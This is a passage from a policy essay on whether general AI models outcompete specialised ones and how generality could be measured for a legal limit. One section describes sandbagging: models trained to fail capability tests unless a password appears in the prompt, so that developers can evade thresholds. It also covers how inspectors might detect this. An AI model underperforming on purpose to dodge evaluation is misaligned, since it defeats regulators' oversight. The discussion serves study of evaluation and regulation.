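The winning Gemini was a general model tuned for olympiad problems, and the losing system was not purely narrow. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* says that Gemini had trained on a collection of solutions and received hints on how to approach such problems. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* credits part of the losing system's progress to a language model with the Gemini architecture. With that and other improvements,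 AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of the olympiad geometry problems of the previous 25 years, up from 54%.

Still, the winning model was much broader than AlphaProof. Two months later, Lin and Cheng (2025) reported in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that a version of the same model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had performed at gold-medal level in that programming contest, which AlphaProof could not have entered.

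General models have since moved beyond school problems. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. The best score on it was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Formal provers still have the advantage that a computer can check every step of their proofs, whereas a person has to read a proof in English, but general models can learn to write formal proofs too.

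### Translation, and the specialised models that laboratories still make

In translation, models tuned for the task still compete with general ones. Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a contest open to translation systems of every kind. In 2024 a general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did best in most of the languages tested, and the organisers subtitled their report *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*. In 2025, human judges put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for most language pairs, but the leader on automatic scoring was a general model that the Chinese company Tencent had tuned for translation. The human judgments deserve more weight, because developers can train a system to do well on automatic scoring.

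The tuned models are much smaller, and this may matter more to buyers than who came first. In January 2026 Google released TranslateGemma, a family of translation models made from its general Gemma 3. Google reported that the version with 12 billion parameters beat the untuned Gemma 3 with 27 billion on an automatic measure of translation quality. Google was assessing its own product, but the claim is believable.

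Laboratories still release specialised models for work with text, but they mostly make them from general ones. Google built its medical model MedGemma on Gemma 3, and OpenAI described GPT-5-Codex, a programming model from 2025, as a version of GPT-5. A customer who buys one of these specialised models still depends on somebody having trained a general model first.

### Fields where narrow models lead

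AlphaFold is the standard example of a narrow model that no general one has replaced. It predicts the position of every atom in a protein from the protein's amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins in other species. Positions in the chain that tend to mutate together probably touch when the protein folds, and the network uses clues like this to predict the structure. It learned to do this from the public archive of structures that biologists had worked out by experiment. The task has little in common with predicting the next word of a web page. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also handles DNA and drug molecules, so models in this field are becoming broader too, but only within molecular biology.

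In weather forecasting, narrow AI has been competing with physics simulations. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) introduced GraphCast, which Google DeepMind trained on 39 years of weather records. GraphCast uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, then repeats this step on its own predictions to produce a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on a single AI chip. It was more accurate than the leading physics simulation on about 90% of 1,380 measures. It has about 37 million parameters, while GPT-3 has more than 4,000 times as many. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model alongside its physics simulation in February 2025.

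Microsoft's Aurora is a foundation model within its field, but it cannot generate text. Its developers trained it on many kinds of atmospheric data and then fine-tuned it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical storms.

Chess engines are still far stronger than general models. In August 2025 the website Kaggle held a knockout tournament for eight general models, and o3 won. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, guessed that it played at a rating of about 1,200, the level of a keen amateur. The best engines are rated above 3,500. General models have improved a great deal since then, but they have to work through moves in text, while an engine examines millions of positions a second. A chatbot would still do better to pass the position to an engine such as Stockfish than to choose the move itself.

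The same is true of predicting protein structures and weather. A general model can run AlphaFold or fetch a forecast, so many people may come to use narrow models without seeing them. The general model would then have replaced the narrow model's interface, but the narrow model would still make the predictions.

Narrow models also remain in use where the task is trivial and the volume enormous. Suppose a payments company checks 100 billion card transactions a year for fraud. If a general model cost a tenth of a cent more per check, the company would pay an extra $100 million a year, and shoppers would wait longer at the till. A small model trained on the company's own records is cheap and fast, and those records contain information about fraud that nobody has published. Spam filters and recommendation systems have similar advantages.

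### Small models for routine work

Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that small models should take over much of the work inside AI agents too. They point out that an agent built on a large general model spends most of its time on repetitive jobs, such as filling in a form for another program or summarising one type of document. The agent's instructions confine the model to a small part of what it can do, so the owner pays for abilities the agent never uses. By their account, a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. A small model can also be more dependable at routine jobs, because developers can train it to answer in one format.

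Under one proposal for converting an existing agent to use small models, the owner records every call the agent makes to the large model, removes private information and sorts the calls into recurring types. For each type, the owner fine-tunes a small model on the records, perhaps by distillation from the large one. Between 10,000 and 100,000 examples should be enough. The large model remains available for unusual calls.

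Belcak and colleagues estimated that small models could handle 60% of the calls in one freely available agent program, 40% in another and 70% in a third. They did not build the replacements, so these are educated guesses. The savings would also be smaller than "10 to 30 times cheaper" suggests. If 60% of calls move to a model that costs a twentieth as much, and all calls are equally long, the bill falls by 57%. Even if the small model were free, the bill would fall by only 60%. The remaining calls are the difficult ones, which probably cost more than average, so the savings would probably be smaller still.

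Belcak and colleagues work for NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run models of all sizes, and they recommend some of NVIDIA's small models and its software for running them. But they acknowledge that a large model serving everybody is easier to keep in use than thirty small ones that each serve a single purpose, and that an idle chip costs as much as a working one. They say "the jury is still out" on whether this cancels the savings from small models. They also concede that the industry has a head start with large models and has invested heavily in data centres designed for them.

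The argument supports a generality limit less than it might seem to, because small models can still be general. Most of the models that Belcak and colleagues recommend are general language models small enough to run on a laptop, and the tuned versions would often be trained on a large general model's answers. An agent made of ten such models, with a large one in reserve, could be as general as the agent it replaced.

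### An argument that specialists will win anyway

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that generality is the wrong goal. One co-author is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning and a prominent critic of language models. They begin by arguing that humans are not general. In their view, humans are good at what evolution required of them and feel general because they cannot see what they are missing. They consider Magnus Carlsen bad at chess, and think he looks good only in comparison with other humans.

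Their theoretical argument rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method outperforms any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. They add that tasks sharing a model can interfere with one another, so an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will probably predict those structures less well than a specialist. They say this is compatible with Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", because a protein model can still benefit from specialising in proteins even if developers need to know less and less about proteins to build it.

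The theorem is true but proves very little here, because nearly all conceivable problems are patternless noise that nobody wants solved. The problems people pay to have solved share a lot of structure, especially those that involve reading and writing, and a method can be good at all of them without contradicting the theorem. Interference between tasks is real, but its size has to be measured by experiment, and Goldfeder and colleagues report no new experiments. Their main example, AlphaFold, supports their argument well. The contest models do not, since o3 outperformed the specialised o1-ioi even though much of o3's training was irrelevant to the contests.

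They also allow that a general system might match the specialists if it "internally recovers specialization". Some large models already work a little like this, sending each piece of text to a few of their many sub-networks. But if that counts as specialisation, their thesis is compatible with one company selling a single model that does everything, which is what a generality limit is meant to prevent.

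They instead want an AI that can quickly learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They suggest that AI with an internal model of how the world works may achieve this, and LeCun has founded a company to develop such models. This goal should alarm anyone who fears general AI. A system that could learn any job on request would be at least as hard to contain as one that had already mastered them all, and it would pass a test meant to limit generality at release because it would not yet have learned those jobs.

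### Which fields fall first

The cases mostly support the view that general models displace specialised ones first where work resembles language and specialist data is scarce, while specialised ones remain in use where the data has its own format or the volume is very high.

| Field | Form of the work | Specialised system compared | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | Text | Tuned general models | General, 2023–24 |
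| Financial questions with calculation | Text and tables | Small model trained for the task | General, 2023 |
| Labelling names and relations in financial documents | Text with fixed labels | Small models trained for the task | Specialised, 2023 |
| Programming contests | Text | Tuned general model with contest software | General, 2025 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Text or formal proof | Formal provers with some general parts | General with extra mathematics training, 2025 |
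| Translation | Text | Tuned general models | General by human judgement, tuned by automatic score, 2025 |
| Protein structure | Positions of atoms | Narrow model | Specialised |
| Weather | Numbers on a grid | Narrow models | Specialised |
| Chess | Moves, which can be written as text | Narrow engines | Specialised |

Scarcity of data is the weakest part of the summary, because programming contests and mathematical olympiads have huge archives of solved problems, yet general models displaced specialised ones there early. Specialised models seem to keep their advantage when they are trained on data that the general developer lacks or has no reason to use. General models learn from medical articles and old contest problems because these are on the internet. A bank's fraud records are not online, and AI laboratories have little reason to train a chatbot on forty years of air pressure readings.

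Chess engines remain far ahead of language models, even though millions of games are recorded in a notation that any language model can read. The number of positions to evaluate explains this better than any special data format, because choosing one good move can mean evaluating millions of positions, and a narrow program needs very little computation for each. There is also little incentive to close the gap, since the chess engine Stockfish is free.

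A data format can also stop being an obstacle to general models. Language models once handled only text, but developers have since trained them to work with images and sound, and could do the same with atmospheric data if it were worthwhile. High volume probably protects specialised models for longer, for the same cost reasons that led large buyers to switch to them first in the earlier worked example.

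Apart from the small financial models, the specialised systems that general models overtook were themselves general models with extra training, or relied partly on one. A law that stopped the development of general models would not bring back independent medical or programming systems, because hardly any existed. It would not affect AlphaFold, GraphCast or Stockfish.

A limit that only stopped general models from getting broader or stronger would instead lead far more companies to tune them for particular fields. Tuning o1 for programming contests gave the resulting model, o1-ioi, a large advantage, which it lost only because a better general model appeared within months, much as ordinary processors once caught up with specialised chips. If a law froze general models at their present level, a company that tuned one for tax or medicine could expect to stay ahead for years.

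## Whether generality can be measured well enough to set a limit

A law to stop general models from becoming broader would need a way to measure how broad they already are. Researchers have proposed many measures, mostly to track progress towards AGI or to sort products into legal classes. A measure that decides whether a company may sell its model must meet stricter requirements. Two inspectors who test the same model should get about the same result, and the developer should not be able to change that result without changing how dangerous the model is. The test has to work before release, and ideally before training, because a model can do harm while it is still in the laboratory. A higher score should also mean more danger, or the law will restrict the wrong systems.

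Cheating on tests used to enforce a generality limit would be unusually hard to prevent. Developers would want their systems to score low, and it is much easier to do badly on purpose than to do well. Developers normally want high scores, so the usual worry is that they have trained their systems on the test questions.

### Counting tasks

*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) compares four ways of identifying a general-purpose system for the European AI Act: how many distinct tasks it can do, how well it does them, how easily it adapts to new ones, and whether it has developed abilities that nobody trained it for. The paper, two of whose three authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, proposes classifying a system as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any one of the four. That is reasonable for deciding who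 has to do extra paperwork, but a ban on the same basis would cover many harmless products.

The most obvious measure of generality is the number of tasks a system can do. One proposal that Uuk and colleagues discuss would count a system as general-purpose if it could foreseeably do at least ten tasks from an official EU list without substantial modification. The EU has no such list, so they suggest some starting points. O*NET, the American government's database of occupations, contains about 19,500 task statements, but it also groups work into some 300 broader activities. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks, one of which is identifying legal chess moves. A threshold of ten would mean something different on each list. O*NET's task statements separate "recommending" economic policies from "advising" on them, so a program that only gave advice on economic policy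 would count as doing two tasks.

Counting what a system can do also requires a pass mark. Uuk and colleagues point out that a rudimentary autocomplete program could in theory write a complex report, but would do it badly. The choice of pass mark can decide which of two systems counts as more general. Suppose a regulator tests two systems in ten domains, and P scores 60 in all of them while Q scores 95 in four and 20 in the other six. With a pass mark of 50, P counts as more general because it passes in ten domains and Q passes in four. If the pass mark rises to 70, Q counts as more general because it still passes in four and P passes in none.

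| Measure | P | Q | More general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains passed at a mark of 50 | 10 | 4 | P |
| Domains passed at a mark of 70 | 0 | 4 | Q |
| Average over the ten domains | 60 | 50 | P |
| Average after splitting each of Q's strong domains into three | 60 | 70 | Q |
| Lowest score in any domain | 60 | 20 | P |

The fourth row is the most troubling. The regulator might decide that "law" is too vague and replace it with contracts, tax and crime. If it splits each of Q's other strong domains into three as well, there are 18 domains, and Q scores 95 in 12 of them. Q's average rises from 50 to 70, even though neither system has changed.

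Tasks have no natural unit. Nobody can check whether contracts and tax are one task or two in the way they can weigh a bag of flour. El-Mhamdi and colleagues ran into the same problem when they asked whether a model that translates messages on a social network is doing "translation" or "social media". A more detailed description produces more tasks, and whoever writes the list decides which areas to describe in more detail. Computer scientists, for example, would probably divide programming into twenty tasks and nursing into one.

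Weighting tasks by their economic value would give them a common unit, but not one that is useful for measuring generality. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once defined AGI by how much money it would make. El-Mhamdi and colleagues observe that the software behind Google's advertising business, which brought in about $238 billion in 2023, would probably count as much more general than any language model under such a definition.

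The trouble with pass marks also affects real tests. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) graded models on 615 questions in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% under the standard rule and 49.6% under a stricter one that gives credit only for complete answers. A law with a limit of 60% would therefore forbid or allow the same model, based on the same answers, depending on which rule an inspector used. The ranking also changed, with Claude Fable 5 slightly behind Sonnet 4.6 under the standard rule and slightly ahead under the stricter one, though both gaps were within the margin of error.

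### Tests designed for people

Psychologists have spent more than a century working out which mental abilities to test, and a regulator could use their list. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), on which Chopra based his proposed limit, already does. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten domains, worth ten points each, come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests for people now follow.

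| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The tasks are often simple, such as planning a trip around fixed flights, folding a shape mentally or recalling yesterday's shopping list. The cap of ten points per domain is an advantage in a measure of breadth, because it stops a model from making up for a poor memory by being superhuman at mathematics.

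The scores are not very repeatable, though. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of publishing a fixed exam, so that testers can use the best questions available at the time and developers cannot simply train their systems on the exam. They expect people to grade systems by hand and say that different graders may give different totals. Researchers can tolerate that variation, but a company facing a ban would dispute its score.

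Borrowing the list also doesn't settle how many domains there should be. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), an earlier version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. That version treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as a single ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count two. If a regulator merged them and gave the nine remaining domains equal weight, GPT-5 would score 61% instead of 57%, which would make it illegal under a 60% limit.

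Another team's paper, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), draws on the same theory but uses five domains, four of them cognitive, and gives half the total weight to the fifth, which covers sensing and movement. A chatbot with no body could therefore score at most 50%, even if it were perfect at everything else.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. They warn that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but could not store memories would in effect have amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticizes equal weighting on similar grounds and doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions should be called generally intelligent.

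### Averages that punish weakness

One response is to use an average that gives more weight to the weakest domains. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies a whole family of averages to nearly the same domain scores. For n domains with scores s₁ to sₙ, the average is

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The average approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and becomes the harmonic mean at −1. GPT-5 gets 58% with the ordinary average, 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. Fourati's preferred measure combines the scores for all values of p between −1 and 1, and gives 24%.

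The 16% is unreliable. GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, which would make the geometric mean of its scores zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on how tiny it is. Replacing it with 1% would have produced about 39%.

These stricter averages were made for deciding whether AGI has arrived, where the embarrassing mistake is to announce it too early. A regulator enforcing a limit has to worry about the opposite mistake, passing a system that should have been stopped. A measure that gives a very able model 0% because it lacks one faculty would let its developer avoid the limit. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes levels with the same problem. To reach a level, a system has to meet a threshold in every family of tasks, and its score in each family is its worst result on any of the tests used, so a single weak family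 would keep it below the limit.

A rule based on the weakest domain hardly depends on how the regulator counts the strong ones. Splitting Q's strong domains changed its average but left its lowest score at 20. But this rule is also the easiest to cheat, because the developer needs a low score in only one domain. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might come from an added module that keeps adjusting a model's weights. A company could submit the model without the module, score zero for memory, and sell the module separately a month later.

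Current products compensate for missing memory by reading very long documents or searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. For a regulator, it makes little difference whether a model remembers a company's passwords or looks them up in a file.

A model's score on the battery is only loosely related to how much harm it could do. A text-only model would lose all the points for vision and hearing and eight of the ten for working memory, so it could score at most 72%, but it might still be outstanding at hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI able to create a pandemic, or to attack power grids and financial systems, could arrive before or after AGI.

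### Difficulty instead of domains

Another way to measure generality uses the difficulty of tasks, which avoids dividing them into domains. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) consider a system fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty. That level may be low, so a system that can do every easy task but no hard ones is general but not very capable.

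They begin with a curve. Let ψ(h) be the proportion of tasks of difficulty h that the system completes. Its capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

To measure how far the successes are spread out along the scale of difficulty, they calculate

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh,

which is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks. The spread, S, and the generality, Γ, are then

S = √(2M − Ψ²) and Γ = 1 / S.

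If the system succeeds at everything up to difficulty Ψ and fails at everything harder, M equals Ψ²/2, so the spread is zero and the generality is infinite. Any other pattern with the same capability includes some successes above Ψ and some failures below it, which make the spread larger. The table applies the formulas to four invented systems on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10.

| What the system can do | Capability Ψ | Spread S | Generality Γ |
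|---|---|---|---|
| Every task up to difficulty 5 and none above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Every task above difficulty 5 and none below | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| Nine-tenths of the tasks up to difficulty 5 and none above | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

The second system could be a specialist that can do even hard tasks in half the subjects but fails even easy ones in the rest. Evaluators can tell that it is a specialist from its failures on easy tasks, without having to name the subjects.

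This helps with the problem of how to count tasks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example of two agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks. The first has much more even scores and seems more general. But each task consists of four questions, and when the same answers are treated as 24 separate questions, the two agents' scores have the same variance. The first agent, which seemed more general, fails every question of one type.

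The mix of questions still affects the results somewhat. Suppose a specialist always succeeds in four of ten equally common subjects and always fails in the others. It completes 40% of tasks at every difficulty, so its capability is 4 and its spread is 4.9. If the examiner includes three times as many questions from its strong subjects, its capability rises to 6.7, but its spread falls only to 4.7. So the measure of generality is far steadier than the average was for Q, but the measure of capability is not.

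Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the formulas to people, rats, apes and computer programs. In one test, 48 people and 12 programs had to continue series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns did very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series and failed simple ones that followed a different pattern. Across thirteen such comparisons, the correlation between generality and capability ranged from −0.32 to 0.92 and was usually weak. This gives some support to a generality limit, since it shows that the two properties don't always rise together and that a regulator could in principle cap one without the other.

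However, the approach depends on a scale of difficulty, and different subjects have different scales. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used the amount of distortion for images and the number of smells to remember for rats. No one knows how much distortion is as difficult as a given number of smells. Even within one subject, the choice of scale can change which system counts as the most general. The researchers compared 419 programs for identifying irises from the size of their petals and sepals. The most general program was a kind of decision tree on one scale and a support vector machine, a quite different technique, on another. The researchers think a universal scale may be possible, but nobody has built one.

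Γ would also make a strange legal limit on its own. An assistant that could do every trivial task and nothing else would have infinite generality, so the law would have to set a threshold for capability too. A developer could also lower Γ easily, as the last row of the table shows. Making a system fail one question in ten at random reduces its Γ from infinity to 0.67 but leaves it nearly as useful. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have a normalised version, which runs from −1 to 1 and would fall by less than a tenth.

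*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, addresses the problem of comparing subjects. It uses 18 scales for what a question demands, such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of a science. A language model rates each question on every scale, and the researchers then find the level of demand at which the model they are testing succeeds about half the time. The resulting profile of abilities depends less on which exam the model took, and it should help an inspector predict whether the model will succeed at a new task. But a regulator who wanted a single number from the 18 scores would still have to choose weights and thresholds.

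### Levels, and the ability to learn

Some researchers prefer broad grades to precise scores. In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind led by Meredith Ringel Morris published the Levels of AGI framework, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the framework's definition of generality as the "range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". The group rates performance separately, by comparing the system with people on a given task. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. Narrow and general systems get separate grades, so AlphaFold can be both superhuman and narrow.

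A lawmaker could easily copy this grid, since it already distinguishes breadth from capability. But it has only two grades of breadth, compared with five grades of performance, not counting the absence of AI. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses five degrees of generality, from agents restricted to a specific task to ones that can move between domains. More degrees let a regulator treat a medical assistant differently from a chatbot, but they also create more boundaries to dispute.

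The grades are already hard to apply consistently. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reports that DeepMind placed the leading language models at "Emerging AGI", the lowest general grade. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that DeepMind judged current systems to be competent narrow AI and not AGI at any level. The confusion is understandable, because DeepMind's table listed ChatGPT as emerging AGI, but DeepMind also considered language models competent at some tasks. If a law banned general systems above a certain grade, developers would pay lawyers to create this kind of confusion.

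DeepMind left the list of tasks for others to settle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, proposes a taxonomy of human cognition for this purpose. According to the paper, existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Those comparisons matter because an inspector cannot place a model at the 90th percentile of skilled adults without testing a reasonable number of them on the same tasks.

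All these measures describe what a system can do now. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) quotes his definition, which accounts for what the system already knew and how much practice it had. He objects to ordinary tests because a developer can get a high score with enough training data. A test of learning would also identify the kind of fast learner that Goldfeder and colleagues want to build.

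Adaptability is the third approach Uuk and colleagues discuss. A face-recognition program is useless without a picture of a face, whereas a language model can take on a new task after seeing an instruction or a few examples. They mention AI Dungeon, a game that used GPT-3 to tell fantasy stories. Players found prompts that gave them access to everything else GPT-3 could do. An inspector who counted only the game's advertised functions would have missed these other abilities.

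The difficulty is deciding how much help to give a model when testing it. A model may fail a task with no examples, manage it with five, and do it expertly after a week of fine-tuning. The software around the model also affects its score. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores on the latest version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Astra got 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A law would have to specify which score counts, since the second may be the better guide to what customers will get, while the first is the fairer comparison between companies.

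Aguilera Briones argues that performance levels, human test batteries and skill acquisition measure three separate quantities, and that more testing will not make them agree. He examined which kinds of definition would support the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms an educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the performance-based definitions did, on evidence from 2024 and 2025. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so this is more an argument than an experiment, but it seems right. The legislature would have to choose a definition according to what it was trying to prevent, because a court could not discover which one is true.

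### When scores rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He explained this with a single underlying factor, *g*. Statisticians look for such factors with factor analysis, which finds the fewest hidden quantities that can account for the correlations between many test scores. Language models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI reported in late 2025 that one dimension, which it interpreted as general capability, accounted for much of the variation in the benchmark scores it had collected. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found that models' abilities correlated highly with the computation used to train them.

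If one factor dominates, breadth and capability are nearly the same in practice, so a limit on breadth would catch roughly the same models as a limit on the average score or on training compute. A regulator might as well use whichever is easiest to check. Supporters of powerful narrow AI want models to become more capable without becoming broader, and that would also be hard to achieve.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the correlations alone. Suppose the market consists of three models that score 30, 60 and 90 in every domain. One factor explains all the differences between them, but the scores don't show whether someone could build Q. Factor analysis describes the systems that developers have chosen to make, and nearly all the models included in these analyses are general. Stockfish and AlphaFold are missing because the tests can't be run on them. A law against breadth would change what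 developers chose to make, and the old correlations might disappear.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues add that *g* describes a population, so it cannot show how general any one member is. A population with a very strong common factor may still include a few extreme specialists. Conversely, when the researchers gave maze puzzles to 496 people, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation in the results, yet some people were very general by the difficulty measure. The problem is worse for software, because anyone could add enough copies of one odd specialist to the sample to make the ordinary systems look like the exceptions. An inspector needs a result for the model being inspected that doesn't change when a competitor releases an unusual system.

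### Low marks on purpose and skills that appear later

Uuk and colleagues warn that developers could escape regulation by deliberately failing to meet a threshold. A developer could simply train a model to refuse or botch certain kinds of question. More subtly, it could train the model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, then give customers the password. Researchers have built models like this to study the problem. An inspector with access to the weights could briefly fine-tune the model on each kind of task and retest it, since a suppressed skill usually returns much faster than a new one can be learned. This would make the test considerably more expensive, and the inspector would have to know which skills to look for.

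An honest developer may also underestimate its model. Uuk and colleagues note that some abilities appear only with the right kind of input. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved the reasoning of early language models, and months after GPT-4's release, Nori and colleagues found a better way to ask it medical questions. A pre-release test result is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of a model's abilities, and a careful regulator would set the limit lower to allow for later discoveries.

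Emergence, the last of Uuk and colleagues' approaches, uses this unpredictability as evidence of generality. Researchers had reported more than a hundred abilities that appeared in larger language models but not in small ones. If a developer keeps finding skills it didn't plan for, the model is probably general. But an absence of surprises doesn't show that a model is narrow, because people may not have looked in the right places. Uuk and colleagues accept that emergence would be a poor test by itself and that regulators often could not apply it in advance.

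Tests also become worse at telling models apart as the models improve. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) lists scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024, scored 40.6%. Later models scored close together, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%, GPT-5.2 Pro at 80.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 79.6%. A legal limit just above 80% would have forbidden Opus 4.5 and allowed the other two because of a handful of problems. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 differed more on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, where Opus 4.5 was 13 points ahead.

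Some of the remaining differences were probably noise. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed, taken from the version most companies use. It found that at least 59% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

Saturation matters less if the limit is low. A model that scores 95% on an easy test is clearly above a limit of 50%, even if the test can't distinguish it from a better model. Saturation matters a great deal if a regulator wants to allow today's best models and forbid next year's, because the old tests no longer separate models that capable. The regulator then needs a harder test and has to decide what score on it is equivalent to the old limit.

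### How much precision the law needs

Supporters of a limit can reply that the law often relies on rough measures. Competition law has a version of the task-counting problem, because a company's market share depends on what counts as the market. In 1956 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the chemical company DuPont had a monopoly. DuPont made about three-quarters of the cellophane sold in the United States, but cellophane was less than a fifth of flexible packaging. The court chose flexible packaging as the market, and DuPont won. Economists have criticised the decision ever since, but governments continued to regulate monopolies, and they developed better methods for defining a market and kept revising them.

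Chopra's comparison with emission standards for car engines also applies to cheating, though he may not have intended that. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise official tests and cut their emissions during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen paid tens of billions of dollars, and the European Union added tests on ordinary roads. A standard that companies can cheat may still be worth having if inspectors can test the product in normal use and the penalties are severe. An AI inspector could likewise buy access as an ordinary customer and compare the product with the model the developer submitted.

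The analogy is weaker when it comes to what the test measures. Nitrogen oxides damage people's lungs, and halving the amount reduces the damage, but there is no comparable reason to think that a model scoring 57% for generality is more dangerous than one scoring 50%. If the test were revised every quarter, as Chopra proposes, a developer might begin training a model under one version and finish under another. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever can revise a definition of AGI has considerable power and often a financial interest in the result. Quarterly revisions would also let companies lobby for changes four times a year.

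How much precision a regulator needs depends on what happens to a system that exceeds the threshold. If the consequence is registration or a closer inspection, mistakes do little harm, and the regulator can follow Uuk and colleagues in counting a system as general if it qualifies on any one of several measures. This rule would catch both P and Q, and a developer would have to game every test to escape it. If the consequence is a ban, the same rule would prohibit many useful products, but a rule that required a system to qualify on more of the measures would be easier to evade.

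Existing measures can tell very narrow systems from very general ones. Any sensible method would find AlphaFold narrow and GPT-5 much broader, however it divided up the tasks. The measures are least reliable for systems in between, such as a scientific assistant built on a language model, and for deciding which of two general models is too general. A law that used a score only to separate AlphaFold from chatbots could probably work with a crude test. *A Narrow Path* needs a more precise one, because it would allow general systems until they become superhuman at general tasks. Tests that compare models with people are among the least settled.

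## How existing laws and bills define general AI

No law in force forbids an AI model for being too general. The laws that mention generality use it to determine which developers must write documentation, test their models or report accidents. Wrongly classifying a borderline model as general would therefore give its developer extra work but would not ban the model. Because the consequences were limited, the drafters could leave their definitions vague. Some bills now in the US Congress include prison sentences, but their definitions are not much more precise.

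### "Significant generality" in the European Union

The EU AI Act has the most complete legal definition. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. The article mentions self-supervised training on a large amount of data as typical, but doesn't require it. It sets no minimum number of tasks or level of competence. It also excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. That exception would probably have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in, a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

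The Act's recitals, introductory notes that guide judges but create no duties, include a criterion that is easier to check. Under one recital, a model should count as significantly general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. Another gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose model, because they can produce many kinds of content.

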